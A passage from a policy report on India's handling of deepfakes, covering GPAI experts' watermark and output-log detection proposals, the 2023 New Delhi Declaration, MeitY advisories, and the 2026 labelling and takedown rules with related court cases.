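*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. With 140 green words out of 200, *z* is about 5.7, and an unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 million times. With 14 out of 20, the same proportion, *z* is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked texts would do as well. This is why the experts expected a detector to give no answer on very short texts. For images and video, the generator can spread a faint pattern over the pixels that viewers do not notice and a matching detector can find.

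The usual attack on a text watermark is to paraphrase the text with a second program, which replaces many of the green words while keeping the meaning.

#### Logs of output

The other method leaves the content unchanged. The company keeps a private log of everything its model generates, and the detector searches it for close matches, much as a plagiarism checker compares an essay with published work. Paraphrasing is less effective against this method because the search can match meaning as well as exact words. Knott and his co-authors thought the method deserved more attention, though they expected people to find ways around it too. It also reduces users' privacy, since the company has to store everything they generate.

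They argued that legislation should require a detector that works "in the current adversarial context", without naming either method, and leave the developer to show that it has one. Modi's question differed mainly in naming a mechanism. A villager with a phone can't use a hidden watermark unless someone also provides the tool that reads it.

#### Limits, and the Mandanna clip

Each detector recognises only its own model's output, so users would need another service that queries many detectors at once. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* makes the same point about watermarks. It concludes that the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most generated content from popular models, and it expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. Open-source models are a particular problem because users can alter the code. The experts replied that most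 of these models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require later versions to keep the detection mechanism, but they admitted that small groups of bad actors would ignore the rule.

The proposal would probably have made little difference to Mandanna. The October paper leaves out simpler AI systems used for tasks such as "image manipulation", and a face-swap program may well be one of those. Even if the rule covered such programs, a detector would only have confirmed that the clip was fake, which a fact-checker did by finding the original. Someone would still have had to get the fake clip removed. The proposal is better suited to large disinformation campaigns, where a platform has to sort through many posts that nobody can trace by hand.

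#### Whether the proposal reached the summit's sessions

India Education Diary reports that Knott, whom it places at the "University of Victoria", was in the session of GPAI's working group on responsible AI on the first morning. It does not report what anyone said. An unnamed professor from the "University of Wellington" who sat on the generative AI panel two days later may also have been Knott. He therefore had at least one chance to present the detection rule, but neither the agenda nor the closing report mentions the rule.

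The project's team did present a report at the Delhi summit, but it was about a pilot project on political hate speech in India. GPAI's *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (2024) is the sequel to that report. The report's subject fits the title of the experts' session on content moderation, held just before the closing ceremony.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The ministers adopted their declaration on 13 December. According to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), Chandrasekhar told reporters that the vote was unanimous and that the council had met for four and a half hours instead of the scheduled three. The article, a news agency report, describes a commitment to drive "a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". Readers could not easily check this because the declaration's text was still not public when the think tank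 Gateway House (2023) commented on the summit later that month.

In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers support developing "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms" collaboratively and commit to keep working on safe AI "within our respective jurisdictions". They did not adopt Modi's proposals for a global framework with a time limit, testing protocols or a watermark.

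The ministers mention false content once, in paragraph 6, where they acknowledge the need to mitigate AI's risks. These include "concerns around misinformation and disinformation", job losses, opaque or unfair systems, and threats to personal data, intellectual property, democracy and human rights. They do not mention deepfakes or agree on any measure against them. At the end of the paragraph, they assign generative AI to GPAI's applied projects, as the terms of reference would suggest.

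Misinformation comes first on the list, possibly because India was the host and had trouble with deepfakes in November. Comparing the list with earlier declarations would help test this explanation.

| Declaration | Wording on false content | Specific measure against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI, Tokyo, November 2022 | None; ministers oppose "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI | None |
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | AI's ability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content"; frontier AI may amplify disinformation | None |
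| GPAI, New Delhi, December 2023 | "Misinformation and disinformation", first in a list of concerns | None |

The Tokyo text (GPAI, 2022) is the only earlier GPAI declaration, since *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan, 2022) describes it as the first. GPAI's ministers added misinformation to their concerns between Tokyo and New Delhi. But ChatGPT came out eight days after the Tokyo meeting, and any group of governments writing about AI a year later would probably have mentioned false content, whichever country hosted.

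Twelve of GPAI's fifteen founding members, including India, had already agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), days before the outcry over the Mandanna video. Its wording is closer to deepfakes than anything in the New Delhi text. The drafters in New Delhi evidently knew the declaration well. Their paragraph 12, which cites Bletchley along with the G7 and G20, refers to working together "in an inclusive manner" towards trustworthy AI that "supports the good of all", and both phrases appear in a single sentence of the Bletchley text.

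India may still have asked for misinformation to come first, since a host has some influence over a draft and the published documents do not show who proposed what. But "deepfake" and "user harm", the terms that would point to India, are both missing, so the wording gives no good reason to attribute the concern to India.

Japan, rather than India, brought a practical proposal on advanced AI to the council. In October, the G7 leaders had adopted principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and called for more project work with GPAI. Japan responded in New Delhi by proposing a new centre in Tokyo to support GPAI's experts, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025).

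India's influence is clear in other parts of the declaration. In paragraph 7 the ministers support India's intention, as lead chair for 2024, to promote "collaborative AI for global partnership" through fairer access to computing power, datasets and software. The phrase is almost identical to the title of a side event on the first day, and computing power and datasets were the first two items Singh had named the week before. Paragraph 9 makes sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI, and Modi and Vaishnaw had both promoted farming as a subject at the opening. Nothing in the published documents indicates that India tried to include deepfakes among these priorities.

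## From the December 2023 advisory to the labelling rules of 2026

### The advisory of 26 December 2023

On 26 December 2023, twelve days after the GPAI summit closed, MeitY sent the advisory that Chandrasekhar had promised. It was largely about what platforms should tell their users, whereas the November letter had mostly concerned what they should do with deepfakes. Mishra's *MeitY issues advisory to curb deepfakes & misinformation on social media* reports Chandrasekhar as saying that the new advisory set out procedures the companies had already "agreed to". JURIST (2023) noted that MeitY did not share the complete letter, but the ministry later listed the main directions in a reply to Parliament, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024).

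Platforms had to explain the prohibited content in Rule 3(1)(b) in clear language when a user first registered, at every login, and whenever the user uploaded or shared something. They also had to warn users of the penalties they could face under the Indian Penal Code, the IT Act and other laws, and state in their terms of service that the platform must report legal violations to the police. Platforms had to give users and victims a simple way to complain, including from inside the app. MeitY also added a direction, unrelated to deepfakes, on advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

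According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the reminders went far beyond the rules of the time, which required platforms to tell users about the consequences of breaking their terms only once a year. MeitY also told platforms to "identify and remove" misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, whereas in November it had asked them to make reasonable efforts to identify such content.

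A warning about prison, shown at upload, might have deterred the man behind the Mandanna clip, since he only wanted followers for a fan page. It would be less likely to stop someone paid to spread a fake during an election.

Chandrasekhar said MeitY would watch compliance in the coming weeks and amend the rules or the law "if and when required". In February 2024 Pramod Tiwari, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government planned a new policy on deepfakes. MeitY replied that it was monitoring compliance and consulting the public, and described the rules it already had. It did not publish draft rules on AI-generated content until October 2025.

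### The legal force of advisories

MeitY warned in the December letter that platforms would lose their safe harbour if they did not comply. They would lose it if they broke the IT Rules. But no rule made the safe harbour depend on following an advisory, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). A platform that reminded its users once a year but ignored the request for reminders at every login would therefore have had a good defence.

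Governing by advisory is open to the objection that it bypasses Parliament. The digital rights group SFLC.in points out that the government must lay rules made under the IT Act before Parliament for thirty days, which allows members of all parties to examine them. An advisory goes straight from the ministry to the companies. The government usually answers that advisories only explain existing duties, and that fairly described most of the November 2023 letter.

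In an advisory on 1 March 2024, MeitY told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, although nothing in the IT Rules required a licence to release an AI model. Start-ups and investors objected, and within days Chandrasekhar said that the requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that left out the permission requirement.

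The revised letter also kept the request that platforms whose tools could produce deepfakes label the output or embed permanent metadata in the file to identify where it came from. This request, too, was missing from the rules, but MeitY made a version of it binding almost two years later.

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a rule that an intermediary "shall comply with and give effect to" the ministry's advisories, guidelines and similar documents, The Tribune reported. Intermediaries would have to comply to keep the safe harbour. According to Jindal Global University, the government said it aimed to strengthen compliance and make its oversight more effective. The government called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", a description the Global Network Initiative disputed in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights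 group in New Delhi, argued in a post quoted by ThePrint that such documents have no basis in the rule-making powers of the IT Act.

The critics have the stronger argument. If advisories only restated binding duties, MeitY would not need a rule to make them binding. Under the proposed rule, a platform that received a letter like the one of 1 March 2024 would risk losing its safe harbour if it waited for the ministry to reconsider. In August 2026 an official said MeitY might bring this provision into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

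### AI-generated content in viral messages

Ministers had justified their urgency in 2023 partly by the danger to elections, and India held a general election from April to June 2024. The best numbers on how much AI-generated material ordinary Indians were receiving come from shortly before the ministers' warnings. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella studied WhatsApp groups in rural India using data volunteered by about 400 people. Their more than 1,000 groups had carried over a million pieces of content. He selected the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 and had each one examined by hand.

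Fewer than a dozen, or about 0.6% at most, were recognisably AI-generated. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic building presented as the new railway station in Ayodhya. Others were religious propaganda, including a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims, and the rest were erotic and inspirational clips. Much of the false material about the war in Gaza consisted of real pictures from other conflicts, such as the war in Syria.

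The volunteers were not a representative sample, and annotators working by eye will miss convincing fakes. The annotators found no AI-generated text, which Garimella says may only show how hard it is to recognise. The study also covers WhatsApp, whereas the Mandanna clip spread mainly on Instagram and Facebook. Still, the study's data came from villagers' phones, and Modi's concern in November was about people in villages who cannot check what they see. False content was reaching these villagers, but very little of the viral content was visibly made with AI.

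The evidence from the election itself is less exact but supports the same conclusion. In March 2024 the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a project of an alliance of Indian fact-checkers, opened a WhatsApp tipline for audio and video that people suspected was AI-generated. It received hundreds of different files, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* reports that the unit's head, Pamposh Raina, said most of the flagged content had been manipulated by simple methods without AI, though she gave no percentage. Because people were sending the unit content they suspected was AI-generated, AI's share of all false election content was probably even lower.

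In one simpler fake, mislabelled footage seemed to show Mallikarjun Kharge, the president of the opposition Congress party, promising to give Hindus' wealth to Muslims. It drew 43,000 views, according to the news site Context. Garimella told the site that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked but was still spreading.

Vaishnaw's description of deepfakes as a new threat to democracy therefore looks exaggerated for 2024, at least as a claim about how many there were. Modi's remark that most people have no way to verify what they see holds up better, because it applies to any kind of false content. Even when deepfakes are rare, they can harm the people shown in them.

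### The 2026 labelling rules

GPAI did not produce the global framework that Modi had requested. When its ministers met again in New Delhi in July 2024, their main decision was to combine GPAI and the OECD's work on AI in a single partnership, which kept the GPAI name. India's next step on deepfakes was to change its own rules.

MeitY published a draft for comment in October 2025. It issued the final amendment on 10 February 2026, giving companies ten days to prepare before it took effect on 20 February. That week, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a much larger successor to the Bletchley meeting, in New Delhi. MeitY published these binding rules six days before the summit opened, whereas in 2023 Chandrasekhar had held back even a non-binding advisory until GPAI's guests had left. MeitY apparently worked in some haste, because its *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, replaced mistaken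 references to the code of criminal procedure with references to the new penal code.

#### What counts as synthetic

The amendment introduces the term "synthetically generated information", which covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer so that the result "appears to be real, authentic or true". The content must also show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to perceive "as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". According to Nishith Desai Associates, MeitY's guidance excludes pure text from the definition.

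The rules contain three exceptions. The first is for routine editing in good faith, such as colour correction, that does not change the meaning. The second covers ordinary documents, presentations and teaching materials, provided nobody uses the exception to forge a record. The third covers changes made only to improve qualities such as accessibility, clarity or translation, if they leave the material parts of the recording alone. The third exception partly answers the question Vaishnaw avoided in November 2023, about a party using AI to put its campaigner's speech into other languages. Subtitles would not need a label, but a cloned voice speaking Tamil with matching lip movements probably would.

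Modi's garba video would still fall outside the definition, because nobody had altered the footage. MeitY's guidance mentions misleading captions, but as something that accompanies synthetic video or audio.

#### Prohibited and labelled content

The 2026 rules prohibit some synthetic content outright. SCC Online (2026) lists forged documents, invasions of privacy, material about obtaining explosives or arms, and sexual content such as child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also lists false depictions of a real person or event that can deceive others. Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures, such as automated filters, to stop users from producing any of this.

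All other synthetic content needs a prominent label on the picture, or a spoken notice before a sound recording. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata, including an identifier for the tool that made the content. The company may not let users remove the label, notice or metadata.

Before a post appears, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether the content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if it is synthetic. MeitY's checking requirement addresses a weakness that GPAI's experts pointed out in 2023, that deceivers will not label their own fakes. However, it places the burden mainly on the platform, while the experts wanted to place it on the developer.

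The draft would have required labels to fill at least 10% of the content. After the consultation, MeitY dropped this requirement and let companies choose the size. It also narrowed the definition of synthetic content to exclude text. But the final rules, unlike the draft, also cover services that only carry or share synthetic content. Nishith Desai Associates think the rules could therefore apply to messaging apps and cloud storage.

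#### Deadlines and safe harbour

| Duty | Limit in 2023 | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a complaint by the person shown about nudity, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Act on other complaints about most of the Rule 3(1)(b) list | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve users' general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
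| Remind users of the consequences of breaking the rules | Once a year | Every three months |

Even the tightened rule on reminders asks for only four a year, far fewer than the December 2023 advisory had demanded.

A large platform fails in its due diligence, and so risks losing its safe harbour, if it knowingly allows prohibited or unlabelled synthetic content or fails to act on it. The rules do not define "knowingly", and it is unclear whether a platform whose detector missed a fake would be at risk. MeitY has now stated in the rules that removing content to comply with them does not breach the safe harbour's condition against selecting or modifying what platforms transmit.

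### The Mandanna clip under the 2026 rules

If Mandanna's manager complained to Instagram at noon today, Instagram would have to act by 2 p.m. instead of noon the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *India* confirms that MeitY's guidance applies the two-hour limit to impersonation and morphed images as well as nudity. But the two hours still begin only when she or someone acting for her complains. If a stranger complained, the platform would have 36 hours. Patel, whose body appears in the video, is still in the same uncertain position.

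The more important change would have come in the three weeks when the clip spread before the outcry. Instagram would have had to ask the man who ran the fan page whether his video was synthetic. He would have had good reason to say no, and Instagram would then have had to check his answer. This would have been easy if his face-swap software had embedded metadata, but if he had used a program on his own computer that embedded none, Instagram would have depended on a detector that could recognise the swap from the picture alone. The visible flaw in the first frames might have helped.

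The clip as he posted it would probably be prohibited, because it falsely showed a real person in a way that could deceive. If he had put "made with AI" across it in large letters, viewers would not be deceived, and the clip might count as permitted content unless a court or platform judged it sexually explicit or an invasion of privacy. Mandanna could still use the two-hour complaint, which has no exception for labelled images.

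### Whether labels and detectors work

Platforms now need reliable detectors, and there is little public evidence that they have them. The government has approved 13 projects on deepfake detection, including Saakshya, AI Vishleshak and a real-time detector for cloned voices, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026). More than 1.1 million people have attended its cyber security workshops. Neither figure shows how well the detectors work, which would require measuring how many fakes they miss and how many genuine videos they flag, on clips that people have compressed and forwarded many times.

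Missed deepfakes and false labels on real videos both matter at this scale. If a platform received a million genuine videos in a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would put false labels on 10,000 real videos. These might include footage that a politician wants people to dismiss as AI-generated. Nishith Desai Associates expect cautious platforms to label so much content that users stop noticing the labels.

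WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them and the company cannot run a detector on its servers to check what people forward. A label embedded in a picture would stay with it when forwarded, but a fake that arrived without a label would remain unlabelled. Garimella warned governments against weakening encryption to address this, partly because he had found little AI content on WhatsApp.

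### Takedowns and the courts

The shorter deadlines have drawn more opposition than the labels. A platform has three hours after receiving an official notice, even at night, to decide whether a post is unlawful. It risks losing its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps the post up, but risks almost nothing by removing it. Nishith Desai Associates, a law firm that otherwise calls the rules a good step, expects broad removals as a result, and some industry bodies have asked MeitY for consultations on the timing.

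Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online government portal, under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. The Internet Freedom Foundation, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026), expected this route to become "the primary censorship tool" because it is fast and involves no hearing, independent review or public disclosure. Officials have used the section against posts by journalists, political parties and activists, according to *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026). In its August statement, reported in *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026), the government presented the three-hour limit and Sahyog as parts of its framework against deepfakes. However, section 79(3)(b) covers all kinds of unlawful content, so the limit applies equally to a written post criticising a minister.

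The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional. The government asked it to take over the challenges to Sahyog from two high courts, and the Court suspended those cases in the meantime, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that on 11 September the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned petitions by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani. A ruling against the government would probably undermine the three-hour limit for official notices, but the labelling duties and the two-hour limit for complaints rest on other provisions.

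In another case, Vikas Vijay Nair petitioned the Gujarat High Court for more regulation, seeking a comprehensive system against deepfakes, especially those of people in public office. In April 2026 the court sought replies from Meta, Google, X and others. X later asked the court to modify a direction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September the Supreme Court halted this case too while it considered a transfer, as Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026) reports.

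Politicians have meanwhile obtained court orders to remove deepfakes. In August the Bombay High Court ordered X, Meta and Google to take down deepfakes of the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026). The Delhi High Court ordered the removal of AI-generated videos and images of Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta, and held that satire may not inflict an "irreparable wound" on a person's dignity (Webindia123, *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta*, 2026). Satire is also a grey area under the 2026 rules. An obvious parody needs no label because it can be distinguished from reality, but viewers will disagree about what is obvious.

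The government has also kept issuing advisories. In November 2026 it sent streaming services and news sites an advisory on nine subjects, including AI-generated content and time stamps on footage, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). Time stamps are a sensible addition because they help with old clips presented as new.

MeitY issued another advisory after a defeat in court. The rules do not require anyone to tell users that the government has had their posts removed, but in October a high court held that natural justice requires them to be told (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). By 2 December MeitY had asked platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. The request does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the IT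 Act (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026).
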